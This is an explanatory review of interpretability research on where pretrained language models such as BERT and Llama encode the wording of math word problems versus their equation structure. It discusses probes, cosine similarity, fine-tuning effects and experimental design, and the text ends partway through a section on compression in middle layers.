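# Which layers of pretrained language models encode surface meaning and which encode abstract problem structure

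## What is being located, and what a layer contains

A pretrained language model is a neural network trained on a large body of text to predict missing or upcoming words. The model represents text as vectors, which are lists of numbers, and revises them in a sequence of processing steps called layers. Researchers have tried to work out what information the vectors contain at each layer. Some of them study how models represent problems, such as school arithmetic word problems. They look for the layers where the vectors reflect a problem's words and story, and the layers where they reflect the relations among its quantities, which determine the equation that solves it.

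The question arises from practical problems. Search and clustering tools compare texts by their vectors, and Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026) point out in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* that this goes wrong when two texts share words but differ in meaning. In arithmetic, the worry is rote learning. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Seeking Patterns, Not just Memorizing Procedures*, cite earlier solvers that still predicted solutions well without seeing the question, presumably by matching the narrative to stories in their training data.

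### How BERT turns a text into hidden states

Much of the evidence comes from BERT, a model that Google researchers released in 2018. BERT is small and old by current standards, but Li and Subramani (2025) note in *Model Internal Sleuthing* that most knowledge of how language models represent language still comes from early models like it. The standard version, BERT-base, has 12 layers and 110 million weights.

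In *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018), a tokenizer splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a vocabulary of 30,000. Each token has a vector of 768 numbers. The model adds one vector for the token's position and another for which of two input segments it belongs to. The result is layer 0, the input embedding. At layer 0, the vector for "cards" is the same whatever the neighbouring words are, as long as its position and segment do not change.

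Each of the 12 layers then computes a new vector for every token. An operation called attention mixes in information from the other tokens, in proportions that the model computes for each text, and a small network then transforms each vector separately. A token's vector after a given layer is called a hidden state. Counting layer 0, BERT-base produces 260 vectors for a 20-token problem, or about 200,000 numbers. From layer 1 onwards, the vector for "cards" can contain information about any other word in the problem, so none of these layers represents only individual words.

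During BERT's pretraining, the training program picks 15% of the tokens at random and replaces most of them with a mask symbol. It then adjusts the weights so that the top-layer vector at each picked position predicts the original token. BERT's top layer therefore has to supply particular words, which matters for any claim that upper layers are abstract. In a second pretraining task, the model has to predict whether two passages followed each other in the source, using the top-layer vector of the CLS token (short for "classification"), an artificial token at the start of every text. Researchers often use the CLS vector as a summary of the whole text, although Devlin and colleagues warn that it is not a meaningful sentence representation without further training.

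That further training is called fine-tuning. A researcher starts from the pretrained weights and trains the whole model on labelled examples of one task. A frozen model keeps its pretrained weights. Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019), in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, froze BERT before examining it, so that its hidden states could not change to suit the examination. *On the Evolution of Syntactic Information Encoded by BERT's Contextualized Representations* (2021) reports that fine-tuning can erase, strengthen or preserve information about syntax, depending on the task. A layer-by-layer result from a fine-tuned model therefore reflects both pretraining and the task. This applies to the BERT of Li and colleagues, which they had trained to produce solution equations.

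BERT is an encoder, so each token can attend to tokens on both sides. Models that generate text, such as the GPT series, are mostly decoders, in which each token can attend only to itself and the tokens before it. This difference matters a lot for word problems because the question usually comes last. In a decoder, the hidden states for "Larry has 9 cards" are the same whatever question follows, whereas in BERT the question can change them from layer 1 on.

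To compare whole texts, researchers have to turn many token vectors into one, a step known as pooling. Mean pooling averages them. For a text of T tokens at layer k,

h(k) = (1/T) × [h1(k) + h2(k) + ... + hT(k)],

where h1(k) is the hidden state of the first token after layer k, and so on. The alternative is to keep a single token's vector: usually CLS in BERT, and the last token in a decoder, since only the last token can draw on the entire text. The choice is easy to overlook. Li and colleagues used the CLS vector for their pictures of problem representations and averaged vectors for their similarity scores, so their two results for the "same" layer concern different objects.

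### What "surface" and "abstract" run together

At least four different properties of a text go under these two names.

Wording is which tokens a text contains, regardless of what they mean. "Larry has 9 cards" and "Larry owns nine playing cards" differ in wording but have nearly the same lexical content, which is what the words mean and what the story is about. Sentence-level grammar and meaning covers tense, number, and who does what to whom. For example, "the hippopotamus eats the cards" and "the cards eat the hippopotamus" use nearly the same words but have very different meanings. Li and Subramani use four verbs to separate word meaning from grammar. A model could group "walked" with "walk", which shares its meaning, or with "jumped", which shares its grammatical form.

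Problem structure is the set of relations among the quantities, which stays the same when the story changes. Researchers usually use the prototype equation as a proxy for it. This is a solution equation with its numbers replaced by slots. The four problems below are loosely adapted from examples in Li and colleagues' paper.

| | Prototype n1 - n2 | Prototype n1 × n2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Cards** | Larry has 9 cards. A hippopotamus eats 4. How many cards are left? | Larry has 9 boxes with 4 cards in each. How many cards is that? |
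| **Mowing** | Frank earns 9 dollars mowing lawns and spends 4. How many dollars are left? | Frank mows 9 lawns and earns 4 dollars for each. How many dollars is that? |

Problems in the same row share a story, and problems in the same column share an equation. If a layer mainly reflects the story, the hippopotamus problem should lie closer to the problem about boxes of cards than to the one about Frank's spending. If the layer mainly reflects problem structure, the hippopotamus problem should lie closer to the one about Frank's spending.

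However, both subtraction problems in the table contain the word "left", and both multiplication problems contain "each". A method that detected only those two words would sort the columns perfectly and would seem to have found problem structure. Natural word problems are full of such cues, so varying the story in an experiment does not necessarily remove them.

The prototype equation is also only a rough substitute for problem structure. "How many more cards does Larry have than Frank?" also gives n1 - n2, although nobody loses any cards. If the slots are numbered in the order the numbers appear, mentioning the eaten cards first changes n1 - n2 to n2 - n1, even though the relations stay the same. Two equations can also match only partly. In the original version of the mowing problem, Frank spends some of the money and then buys games with the rest, which gives (n1 - n2)/n3. For training,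 Li and colleagues counted this problem as similar to Larry's because its equation contains the same subtraction.

The usual summary of the research, "surface below, abstract above", has several versions. In *What does BERT learn about the structure of language?*, Jawahar, Sagot and Seddah (2019) placed surface features in BERT's lower layers, syntax in the middle and semantic features at the top. Their surface features were sentence length and the presence of particular words. Their semantic features included tense, whether the subject is singular or plural, and whether two clauses have swapped places, which are all matters of sentence-level grammar and meaning rather than problem structure. Li and colleagues put lexical semantics in the lower layers and prototype equations in the higher ones. Rizwan and colleagues describe, and dispute, a version in which hidden states move from local wording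 towards the meaning of the whole sequence.

Evidence for one version of the claim does not count as support for another. For example, a layer might encode that a sentence is in the past tense without encoding which quantity to subtract from which. The version that needs testing is the strongest one, that the lower layers of a pretrained model encode a problem's wording and lexical content and the upper layers encode its structure.

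### Three readings of "layer k encodes X"

The verb "encodes" is also ambiguous. Saying that a layer encodes a property can mean that the property can be decoded from that layer, that it largely determines the distances between texts there, or that the model uses it there. A toy example can separate these three meanings, but it first needs a measure of similarity.

Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which equals their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. For (3, 4) and (4, 3), the dot product is 3 × 4 + 4 × 3 = 24 and both lengths are 5, so the similarity is 24/25 = 0.96. For (3, 4) and (6, 8) it is 1, because the vectors differ only in length, which doesn't affect the similarity. Vectors at right angles, such as (3, 4) and (-4, 3), have a similarity of 0, and opposite vectors have a similarity of -1. If all vectors have length 1, ranking pairs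 from nearest to farthest by ordinary distance gives the same order as ranking them from most to least similar by cosine, because the squared distance equals 2 minus twice the cosine.

Suppose that a layer held only two numbers per problem. The first is 10 for cards and -10 for mowing. The second is 1 for subtraction and -1 for multiplication, so the operation is perfectly decodable from its sign. But the two card problems, (10, 1) and (10, -1), have a cosine of 0.98, while the two subtraction problems, (10, 1) and (-10, 1), have a cosine of -0.98. Anyone comparing distances would therefore conclude that the layer encodes the story. The four vectors also don't show whether the model uses the operation, which depends on what the later layers do with the second number.

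Evidence for decodability comes from probes, small classifiers that researchers train to predict a property from a model's hidden states. A probe's success depends partly on what the probe itself can compute. Devlin and colleagues trained a two-layer recurrent network on frozen BERT-base vectors to find the names of people, places and organisations in text. It scored 95.6 on their development data with vectors from the second-to-last layer and 94.9 with those from the last layer. It still scored 91.0 with vectors from layer 0, which contain no information about context, but the recurrent network could combine information across words itself. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) treats decodability as a property of the reader, here the probe, and treats what controls the model's behaviour as a separate, causal matter.

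Cosine similarities, clusters and pictures bear on the second reading. Most of the pictures come from t-SNE, which draws high-dimensional points on a plane so that close neighbours tend to stay close. Results of this kind can disagree with probes even on the same vectors, as Reimers and Gurevych (2019) showed in *Sentence-BERT* with vectors from BERT's output layer. They first measured how well cosine similarity matched human ratings of how alike two sentences are. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement in ranking, averaged BERT vectors scored 54.81 and CLS vectors 29.19. Both scored below averaged vectors from GloVe (61.32), an older method that gives each word one vector regardless of context. They then trained simple classifiers on the same kinds of vectors for seven tasks, such as judging the sentiment of a review. Here averaged BERT vectors reached 84.94% and CLS vectors 84.66%, both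 above GloVe's 81.52%. Reimers and Gurevych explain that cosine similarity treats all dimensions equally, whereas a classifier can give some of them more weight.

Imbalances as large as the one in the toy case occur in trained networks. *Representation biases* (2025) describes a model that had to output two yes-or-no features, one easy to compute from the input and one hard. The easy feature accounted for over 50% of the variance in the second-to-last layer and the hard one for about 5%, although the final step was the same for both. If problem structure is harder to compute than topic, which seems likely, distances will tend to understate it.

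The third reading is the most demanding. *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses Harding's view that a system represents something only if it uses the information to perform its task. Only interventions test this directly. A researcher changes a hidden state and checks whether the output changes. In activation patching, for instance, the researcher replaces the hidden state with one copied from another run of the model.

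Interventions and probes often give different results. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) took a probe that detects true and false statements in Gemma 2 9B and split the model's hidden states into many features. Switching off features that mattered to both the probe and the model's behaviour flipped up to 27% of outputs. Switching off the same number of features that mattered only to the probe flipped 6%, compared with 1% for random features. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found mismatches in both directions in image models that count objects. Probes could recover the count from the object tokens in the final layer, where patching those tokens no longer affected the answer. In the middle layers, patching them did change the answer, although probes recovered little of the count from them.

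## Matched pairs of word problems compared at every layer

Li and colleagues claim that problem structure replaces lexical content as depth increases. Their main evidence is a comparison of 40 pairs of word problems at every layer of BERT. They also visualized the layers and used what they saw to design a training method that groups problems by equation.

### The model

Li and colleagues joined BERT-base to a tree decoder, a network that writes an equation one node at a time. The equation (n1 - n2)/n3 forms a tree with the division at its root, the subtraction on the left branch and n3 on the right. The decoder starts at the root, so it first has to choose the operation that a person would carry out last. It then works down the branches, assigning a probability to each operator and number that could come next. The probability of the whole equation is the product of these:

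P(equation) = P(y1) × P(y2) × ... × P(ym),

where y1 is the symbol at the root and m is the number of symbols. Training adjusts the weights to make the correct equation more probable.

The decoder starts from BERT's CLS vector, so training pushes this vector to differ between problems that need different equations.

The problems came from Math23k, which contains about 23,000 Chinese elementary-school problems, including 1,000 test problems, and MathQA, which contains about 37,000 English multiple-choice problems. To train and score solvers, Li and colleagues used a version of MathQA that has 2,410 test problems and equations in Math23k's format.

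### What the pictures and the pairs showed

Li and colleagues first plotted the CLS vectors with t-SNE, using one colour for each prototype equation. One series of plots shows the top layer over the course of training, and another shows the layers of the best model, reached after 43 epochs. Problems with the same equation moved closer together during training, and the groups were clearer in higher layers than in lower ones.

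These pictures contain no information about the stories, so Li and colleagues also collected two sets of 20 pairs. In the first set, the paired problems had similar wording but different prototype equations, like the two card problems in the table above. In the second, they had the same equation but different themes, like the hippopotamus problem and Frank's spending. At every layer, they averaged each problem's token vectors and computed the cosine similarity between the two averages in each pair. The average similarity of the same-story pairs was high in the lower layers and fell with depth, while that of the same-equation pairs rose.

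Li and colleagues then tested whether the position of a problem's vector was linked to wrong answers. They averaged the vectors of all problems with the same equation to get a centre, then measured each problem's cosine similarity to the centre for its equation. (They call the measure "cosine distance", but treat higher values as closer.) They sorted the problems into bands of 0.1 on this measure and counted how many the model solved in each band. Problems far from their centre were more likely to get a wrong equation. A misplaced vector may cause the decoder to produce the wrong equation, or unusual phrasing may both move a problem away from the centre and make it hard to solve.

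### Weaknesses of the pair comparison

Part of the pattern follows from the choice of vectors. Two problems that share most of their words already have similar average vectors at layer 0, before BERT has mixed in any context, so their similarity cannot rise much. The CLS vector is identical for every problem at layer 0 because its token, position and segment are always the same. Groups can appear in the CLS pictures only after attention has copied information from the rest of the text, so some increase in grouping with depth is inevitable.

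The comparison also lacks pairs that share neither story nor equation. If the upper layers lost the wording and kept nothing about the equation, the similarity of same-story pairs would fall to that of two arbitrary problems. If that baseline similarity rose with depth, as anisotropy can cause, the similarity of same-equation pairs would rise with it, and the two curves would slope in opposite directions even though no layer reflected the equation. The t-SNE plots count against this explanation because they show groups by equation, but they use CLS vectors rather than averages.

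Twenty pairs is a small sample, and Li and colleagues give no rule for choosing them. If similarities varied from pair to pair with a standard deviation of 0.1, an average over 20 pairs would have a standard error of 0.1/√20, or about 0.022. Two such averages would have to differ by about 0.06 for the difference to be unlikely to arise by chance.

Li and colleagues also conclude that lexical semantics affects problem-solving at the lower layers, but similarities can't show what the decoder uses.

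### Equations that a few words give away

Even a clean grouping by equation could come from cue words such as "left" and "each". In *Are NLP Models really able to Solve Simple Math Word Problems?*, Patel, Bhattamishra and Goyal (2021) tested how much solvers rely on such cues. They trained three solvers on complete problems from two English collections, MAWPS and ASDiv-A, then deleted the question from every test problem. The best solver still correctly answered 77.7% of MAWPS and 64.4% of ASDiv-A, compared with 88.7% and 82.2% when the question was present. Another solver, with the same type of tree decoder as Li and colleagues' model, scored 76.2% and 60.7% without the question.

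The text before the question can already suggest which operation a word problem needs. After "Larry has 9 cards. A hippopotamus eats 4", subtraction is likely whatever the question is.

Patel and colleagues then built a solver that had no information about word order. It solved 77.9% of MAWPS and 51.2% of ASDiv-A, whereas always guessing the most common equation solves 17.7% and 21.2%. The solver usually put nearly all its attention on a single word. In one problem, John delivers 3 letters at "every" house and visits 8 houses, and the solver correctly multiplied 3 by 8. When the researchers changed the problem to say that John delivered 24 letters in all and asked for the number of houses, the solver still attended to "every" and multiplied 3 by 24.

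So a vector that encoded little more than the word "every" would place many problems in the right equation group. But cue words don't explain all of the solvers' success. When the question was restored to the ASDiv-A problems that the best solver had gotten wrong without it, the solver got 63.3% of them right.

To remove the shortcuts, Patel and colleagues wrote SVAMP, a set of 1,000 problems made by varying 100 existing ones. In one example, Jack has 8 pens, Mary has 5, and Jack gives 3 to Mary. The answer is 8 - 3 if the question asks how many pens Jack has now, but changing that one name to Mary makes it 5 + 3. The best solver scored 43.8% on SVAMP, and the solver without word order scored 18.3%, not far above the 11.7% from always guessing the most common equation. Li and colleagues tested their model only on the ordinary Math23k and MathQA problems, which can still contain such cues.

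### Training a model to group problems by equation

If wrong answers come from vectors far from their centre, pulling the vectors of similar equations together might reduce errors. Li and colleagues did this with contrastive learning, which trains a model to place some examples close together and others far apart.

Li and colleagues began by finding two partners for each problem. The positive partner has an equation tree that matches the problem's own tree, either as a whole or in one of its branches, so the original mowing problem is a positive partner for the hippopotamus problem. The negative partner has a tree with the same number of nodes but different operators, such as n1 × n2. They call this a hard negative, since a tree of a completely different size would be too easy to tell apart from the problem's own.

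The model then processes all three problems, and the decoder produces a vector for every node of each tree. Let e be the root vector of the original problem, e- the root vector of the negative partner, and e+ the vector of the node where the matching part of the positive partner begins. For the mowing problem, e+ belongs to the subtraction and not to the division above it. The contrastive loss for the three problems is

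max(0, η + sim(e, e-) - sim(e, e+)),

where sim is cosine similarity and η is a margin, set to 0.2. If the similarities are 0.6 to the positive partner and 0.5 to the negative one, the loss is 0.2 + 0.5 - 0.6 = 0.1, and training pushes them further apart. If they are 0.8 and 0.5, the sum is negative, the loss is 0, and these three problems exert no further pressure.

Li and colleagues added this loss, multiplied by 5, to the ordinary loss for producing the correct equation. Some problems have no positive partner, for example when the solution is a single number with no operator, so the team trained the model on the triples first and then on the whole dataset.

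They also ran a bilingual version with a multilingual BERT, in which a Chinese problem had a positive partner in English and a negative partner in Chinese. This is harder because training pushes the problem away from the partner in its own language.

The table gives the percentage of correct answers. The last column is the standard error of the gain, calculated as if the two models had been tested on separate random samples of problems.

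| Test set | Training languages | Without contrastive loss | With contrastive loss | Gain | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math23k | One | 82.4 | 83.2 | 0.8 | 1.7 |
| Math23k | Two | 80.5 | 83.9 | 3.4 | 1.7 |
| MathQA | One | 75.1 | 76.3 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| MathQA | Two | 73.5 | 76.3 | 2.8 | 1.2 |

For the first row, the standard error is √[(0.824 × 0.176 + 0.832 × 0.168)/1000] = 0.017, or 1.7 percentage points, about twice the gain of 0.8. But both models answered the same 1,000 problems, so the true error is probably smaller. If there were 100 problems that only one of the two models got right, the standard error would be about 1.0 point. The gain of 0.8 would still be within the range of chance, while the gain of 3.4 would be well outside it.

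The scores vary with the choice of margin as well as with sampling error. In the two-language version, changing the margin alone moved the Math23k score between 81.8% and 83.9%, and the headline figure is the best of the five settings. All five scores were above the 80.5% baseline, so the gain doesn't depend entirely on choosing the best margin. But that baseline was weak. Mixing the languages without the contrastive loss gave a score 1.9 points below the one-language model's 82.4%, and much of the 3.4-point gain made up for that drop. Li and colleagues suggest that problem patterns are independent of language, but the support for this is weak, since the best two-language model beat the best one-language model by 0.7 points on Math23k and tied with it on MathQA.

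Contrastive training tightened the groups. The Calinski-Harabasz index, a standard clustering score that compares the spread between groups with the spread inside them, rose on both training and test problems. It is less clear whether tighter groups mean a better grasp of structure. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2022) trained a very similar combination of BERT and tree decoder in *Textual Enhanced Contrastive Learning for Solving Math Word Problems*. Their positive partners had the same equation but dissimilar text, and their negative partners had similar text but a different equation. The Math23k score rose from 82.9% to 84.1%.

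They also wrote 400 harder problems by making small edits to Math23k problems, such as turning a known number into the unknown. On these, the same contrastive training raised the score only from 55.5% to 57.2%, about half a standard error. The score reached 69.5% when Shen and colleagues added problems edited in the same ways as candidate partners. Some of that improvement may come from familiarity with the edits. Still, pulling together existing problems with the same equation did little to help the solver when a small change in wording altered the equation.

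The two groups got opposite results on partial matches. In the two-language version, Li and colleagues scored 83.9% with matching branches and 82.3% with only identical equations. Shen and colleagues scored 84.1% with identical equations and 83.2% with a rule that accepted the nearest available equation. Their rules for partial matches differ, and both gaps are smaller than the 1.7-point standard error for independent samples. *Learning by Analogy* (2024) applies the same basic idea, using problems with matching computation graphs to train an encoder that finds worked examples for a language model to follow.

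### What fine-tuning does to the layers

The main limitation of the layer result is that it comes only from a fine-tuned BERT. Li and colleagues report no layer curves for a frozen BERT or one with random weights. Their figures show the groups growing during fine-tuning, so the final one can't show how much of the grouping came from pretraining.

Other research suggests that fine-tuning can produce this pattern on its own. In *What Happens To BERT Embeddings During Fine-tuning?*, Merchant, Rahimtoroghi and colleagues (2020) compared BERT-base before and after training on several tasks. At each layer, they measured how similar thousands of tokens were to one another, once in the original model and once in the fine-tuned one, and correlated the two sets of similarities. A correlation of 1 would mean that the tokens' relative similarities had not changed. After training on whether one sentence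 follows from another, the second-to-last layer still had a correlation of 0.84. After training to find answers in a passage, the layers stayed close to the original up to layer 7 and then diverged steeply. Training on grammatical links between words changed the model from layers 4 and 5 upwards.

In all three cases the lowest layers changed least. Merchant and colleagues suggest that optimisation may partly explain this, because the training signal is strongest near the output. When they froze part of the model during training on sentence pairs, BERT lost little accuracy as long as its last two layers could change.

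The lower layers of Li and colleagues' model may well resemble those of pretrained BERT, so equation training probably didn't cause the high similarity of same-story pairs there. Such training would affect the upper layers most. Li and colleagues also trained for much longer than the usual three or so passes for BERT, which gave the layers more opportunity to change.

In *A Closer Look at How Fine-tuning Changes BERT*, Zhou and Srikumar (2021) divided labelled points into non-overlapping clusters that each contained only one label. When the task was to sort questions into 50 types using the CLS vector, BERT-base's top-layer vectors formed 162 clusters before fine-tuning and 51 afterwards, almost one per label. On tasks where the labels were already separate, fine-tuning pushed them further apart. Li and colleagues saw the same pattern in their pictures, with prototype equations in place of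 question types.

Zhou and Srikumar also found that fine-tuning largely preserved the relative positions of the groups. Pretrained BERT may therefore already have had a rough arrangement by equation, which fine-tuning then sharpened.

*Relational Schemata in BERT Are Inducible, Not Emergent* (Gawin, 2025) compared frozen and fine-tuned models using pairs of concepts instead of word problems. The 3,600 pairs were split equally into three classes: categories (a dog is an animal), parts (a wheel is part of a car) and functions (a stove is for cooking). A simple classifier on frozen CLS vectors identified the class 79% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. After fine-tuning, BERT reached 90%.

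The distances changed much more. Gawin correlated the dissimilarities between CLS vectors with an ideal pattern in which pairs of the same class are close and all others are far apart. The correlation was 0.04 in the frozen model and 0.77 in the fine-tuned one. In the fine-tuned model, it began to climb steeply at layer 5, passed 0.7 by layer 8 and stayed above 0.75 from layer 9 to layer 12. Because the frozen model showed almost no such pattern, this curve is not good evidence that pretraining organises BERT's upper layers by abstract relations. Gawin gives no layer-by-layer curve for the frozen model. The frozen model might do better with averaged vectors, since Reimers and Gurevych found that CLS vectors without fine-tuning are a poor basis for cosine comparisons of sentences.

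For arithmetic, the closest evidence comes from *Measuring and Improving BERT's Mathematical Abilities by Predicting the Order of Reasoning* by Piekos, Michalewski and Malinowski (2021). They trained BERT on written solutions to multiple-choice problems. One training task was to detect whether two neighbouring steps had been swapped. They then made t-SNE plots of 2,500 problems whose solutions used a single operator. The operators were better separated with this training than without it, although the task contained no operator labels. Learning from solutions was apparently enough to improve the grouping, so it is again risky to attribute groups in a model that has had further training to pretraining.

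### Word problems in models without equation training

The closest later test avoids this difficulty by using a general-purpose model. In *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility*, Qu and Gomes (2026) studied Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, Meta's instruction-tuned decoder with 80 layers. They used 1,200 problems from 75 templates, where problems from the same template share an outline but have different names and numbers. At every layer, they took the hidden state just before the model answers and computed the cosine similarity between these states for pairs of problems from the same template and for pairs from different templates.

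At layers 22 and 36, pairs from different templates became less similar, while pairs from the same template stayed equally similar. At layer 40, pairs from the same template also began to differ more. Qu and Gomes interpret these changes as steps in which the model strips away the story, plans the operations and then inserts the numbers. The similarities alone don't establish this, because problems from the same template share most of their wording as well as their structure. A layer that had only become more sensitive to wording would also separate the templates.

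Probes provide better evidence. Qu and Gomes trained the probes on some templates and tested them on others, so that memorising an outline would not help. At layer 22, accuracy for names and objects from the story fell from 0.78 to 0.53, which is chance, while accuracy for the operators rose. Accuracy for the numbers in the calculation jumped to 0.77 at layer 40, and accuracy for the final answer reached 0.93 at layer 80. The probes used only one token position, so the names may still have been decodable from other tokens.

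In this model, information about the operations becomes available about a quarter of the way up, and the top layer contains the answer. In Li and colleagues' model, the grouping by equation was clearest at the top. The models probably differ because the top layer has to supply whatever comes next, which is an equation for the tree decoder in Li and colleagues' model and the digits of the answer in this one. Patching experiments also point to the middle of the network. In Qu and Gomes's experiments, the choice of operations was settled by layer 36 of 80, and *Can LLMs Reason Abstractly Over Math Word Problems Without CoT?* (2025) reports a comparable step at about layers 13 and 14 of the smaller Llama-3 8B.

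In two studies of other kinds of problem, structure was also hard to detect in the top layer. *The Curious Case of Analogies* (2025) compares stories that have the same relations but different characters with stories that share only vocabulary. Probes distinguished the two kinds best in the middle layers. *Shaping Schema via Language Representation as the Next Frontier* (2026) presents the same logic-circuit problems to Qwen3-32B in 15 formats and averages the hidden states in the last layer. Format accounted for 96.8% of the variance and logical content for the remaining 3.2%. Averaging weights every token equally, so it may exaggerate the effect of notation, but Li and colleagues used the same kind of pooling for their pairs.

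### A design that would separate the explanations

A decisive experiment would cross the stories with the equations, as in the table of four problems above. The hippopotamus problem would have three partners: one with the same story and a different equation, one with a different story and the same equation, and one that differs in both. At each layer k, the experimenter would calculate

story effect(k) = sim(same story, different equation) - sim(both different)

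equation effect(k) = sim(different story, same equation) - sim(both different).

Suppose the three similarities at some layer were 0.90, 0.81 and 0.80, in the order above. The story effect would be 0.10 and the equation effect 0.01. Without the last partner's 0.80 for comparison, 0.81 might look like strong evidence that the layer reflects the equation.

The wording of matched pairs needs as much care as the story. In *Retrieved but not ranked*, Rashid and Kellis (2026) took 500 competition problems and searched a collection of 117,088 for an equivalent of each in different words. The collection also contained near-misses that kept the wording but changed the mathematics. With the most heavily reworded problems, two commercial-grade embedding models, which turn each text into one vector for searching, never ranked the equivalent problem first. In one example, a near-miss with a single inequality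 reversed had a similarity of 0.860 to the original, while the true equivalent, with its variables renamed, had 0.821. With no successes in 500 attempts, the true success rate is very probably below 0.6%. Rashid and Kellis tested only the models' final vectors, but the same kind of problems could be used to test every layer. For school arithmetic, SVAMP already has suitable pairs, such as the questions about Jack's pens and Mary's.

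The number of items needed depends on how small an effect the experimenter wants to detect. If the differences had a standard deviation of 0.1 across items, an effect of 0.01 would equal two standard errors with about 400 independent items. Problems from the same template are not independent, so the calculation should treat the template as the unit, as Qu and Gomes did for their confidence intervals.

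The same items should then go through several versions of the encoder: one with random weights, one with frozen pretrained weights, and one fine-tuned to produce equations, with some equations held back for testing. A version fine-tuned on the same problems to name the story's topic would be a useful control. If its upper layers grouped problems by story, the order of the layers in Li and colleagues' result would reflect the training target. All versions need the same pooling, preferably both CLS and averaged vectors, and several training runs. If the equation effect rose with depth only after equation training, that training would have caused it. If the effect also rose in the frozen encoder, and cue words could not explain it, pretraining would have put problem structure in the upper layers.

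## Tests that set wording against meaning in general-purpose models

Several studies from 2026 compare wording and meaning in ordinary sentences, which are easier to control than word problems. Most of the models had only general training, so differences between their layers can't come from fine-tuning on the task under study, as they can in the BERT that Li and colleagues trained to produce equations.

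### Triplets in which the wrong sentence shares the words

Rizwan and colleagues tested models on triplets of sentences. Each triplet has an anchor, a paraphrase in different words, and a distractor that keeps most of the anchor's words but changes the meaning. At each layer k, the researchers turned every sentence into one vector, scaled it to length 1, and measured the distances between the three vectors. The success rate is

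SR(k) = the share of triplets in which d(a, p) < min{d(a, x), d(p, x)},

where a is the anchor, p the paraphrase, x the distractor and d the distance at layer k. The anchor and the paraphrase have to be closer to each other than either is to the distractor.

One of their triplets has the anchor "A motorcycle is parked inside of a building", the paraphrase "The building contains the parked motorcycle", and a distractor that replaces "inside" with "outside". The distances below are invented.

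| | Anchor to paraphrase | Anchor to distractor | Paraphrase to distractor | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer A | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.65 | Failure |
| Layer B | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.62 | Success |
| Layer C | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.45 | Failure |

Layer A fails because the anchor is much closer to the distractor, which shares its words (cosine similarity 0.97), than to the paraphrase (0.82). Layer B passes by a small margin, which counts the same as a large one. Layer C fails because the paraphrase is closer to the distractor than to the anchor, even though the anchor is closer to the paraphrase than to the distractor. If the distances were unrelated to wording or meaning, each of the three pairs would be the closest equally often, and the success rate would be about one third.

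The triplets came from two datasets. One, CounterFact, contains unfinished statements of fact, such as the anchor "Justin Fleming was originally from". The paraphrase uses "was native to" instead, and the distractor is about Andrew Durante. Rizwan and colleagues ran 125,000 of these comparisons. However, the anchor and the paraphrase share the name, so a layer that only matched names would pass.

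The other dataset, SugarCrepe++, prevents this shortcut. *SUGARCREPE++ Dataset* (2024) extends an older collection that paired a correct caption for a photograph with an incorrect one in similar words. It adds a second correct caption that means the same as the first but uses different words. Rizwan and colleagues used only the 4,752 caption triplets, without the photographs. Some of the incorrect captions replace an object, an attribute or a relation, while others swap two objects or two attributes within the caption.

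The researchers tested pretrained and instruction-tuned versions of two decoder families, Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3. Shared words caused errors at every depth. The success rate often dipped in the middle layers, then recovered and levelled off, when they averaged the token vectors. When they used the last token's vector, it stagnated or rose slowly over the same layers. Only the later layers separated paraphrases from distractors more reliably, and they still often failed on SugarCrepe++. The instruction-tuned models matched the pretrained ones through about the first half of the layers and then improved faster. This resembles the pattern in BERT, where fine-tuning changed mainly the upper layers.

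Two other models, Qwen3-Embedding-8B and KaLM-Embedding-Gemma3-12B, were trained to place texts with similar meanings close together. They were almost perfect on CounterFact. On SugarCrepe++, they did best when the distractor changed the main object and did poorly when it changed only an attribute or a relation. This weakness matters for word problems, where changing one relation can turn a subtraction into an addition without changing the people or objects.

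Shared wording also affects tools built on hidden states. BERTScore rates a summary by comparing its token vectors with those of a reference. Rizwan and colleagues asked a language model to write texts that reused a document's words but were about something else. For 64% of 500 documents, BERTScore rated such a text at least as highly as the genuine summary. They also edited the weights of Llama-3-8B to change 2,000 facts, then prompted the model about other facts. The edits changed its top prediction for 56.6% of the prompts worded like the edited fact and for 49.3% of those worded differently. This gap is modest, but it is a difference in the model's output, not just in distances between vectors.

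### A dip in the middle layers

A low success rate can mean that a layer reflects wording strongly or that it reflects meaning weakly, so Rizwan and colleagues measured each separately.

To test for wording, they trained a linear probe at each layer to identify the input token from its hidden state. The probe multiplies the hidden state by a matrix, adds a constant vector, and picks the token whose input embedding has the highest cosine similarity with the result. Its accuracy was high in the earliest layers and lowest across roughly the middle half of the network. Accuracy partly recovered in later layers and fell again near the output.

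Li and Subramani found a steadier decline for a related property, a word's dictionary form ("walk" for "walked"). Linear classifiers identified it with an accuracy of 0.8 to 1.0 in the early layers of English models and less accurately in deeper layers. The decline was steepest in encoders such as BERT, while large decoders kept more of the information. Accuracy for inflection, such as past tense, stayed near 0.9 to 1.0 in all layers, so grammatical information was already available in the early layers, where the dictionary form was easiest to identify.

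Rizwan and colleagues tested meaning with tasks from MTEB, a standard benchmark for text vectors. On classification, retrieval, judging whether two texts match, and rating how similar two sentences are, scores rose from the early layers, dipped in the middle and recovered near the top. Reranking and clustering had no dip. Reranking scores, which measure how well a model orders search results, hardly changed with depth, and clustering scores generally improved, though unevenly. The best layer was usually among the last few, but not always the last.

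So the middle layers had the most errors from shared words, and tokens were also least decodable there. These findings are compatible because two captions that share nearly all their tokens go through nearly the same computations, so their vectors can stay close together even where a linear probe can't recover the tokens. If those layers also encode meaning weakly, the paraphrase's shared meaning won't bring its vector closer.

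One possible cause of the dip is compression, which Rizwan and colleagues measured with an entropy score. They took the dot products between all the token vectors of a text, arranged them in a matrix, and divided the matrix by the sum of its diagonal. The eigenvalues μ1, μ2, ... of the result add up to 1, and the entropy is

H = -(μ1 log μ1 + μ2 log μ2 + ...).

If the vectors of a text's ten tokens all pointed in the same direction, one eigenvalue would be 1 and H would be 0. If they had equal lengths and were at right angles to one another, each eigenvalue would be 0.1 and H would be log 10, or about 2.3.

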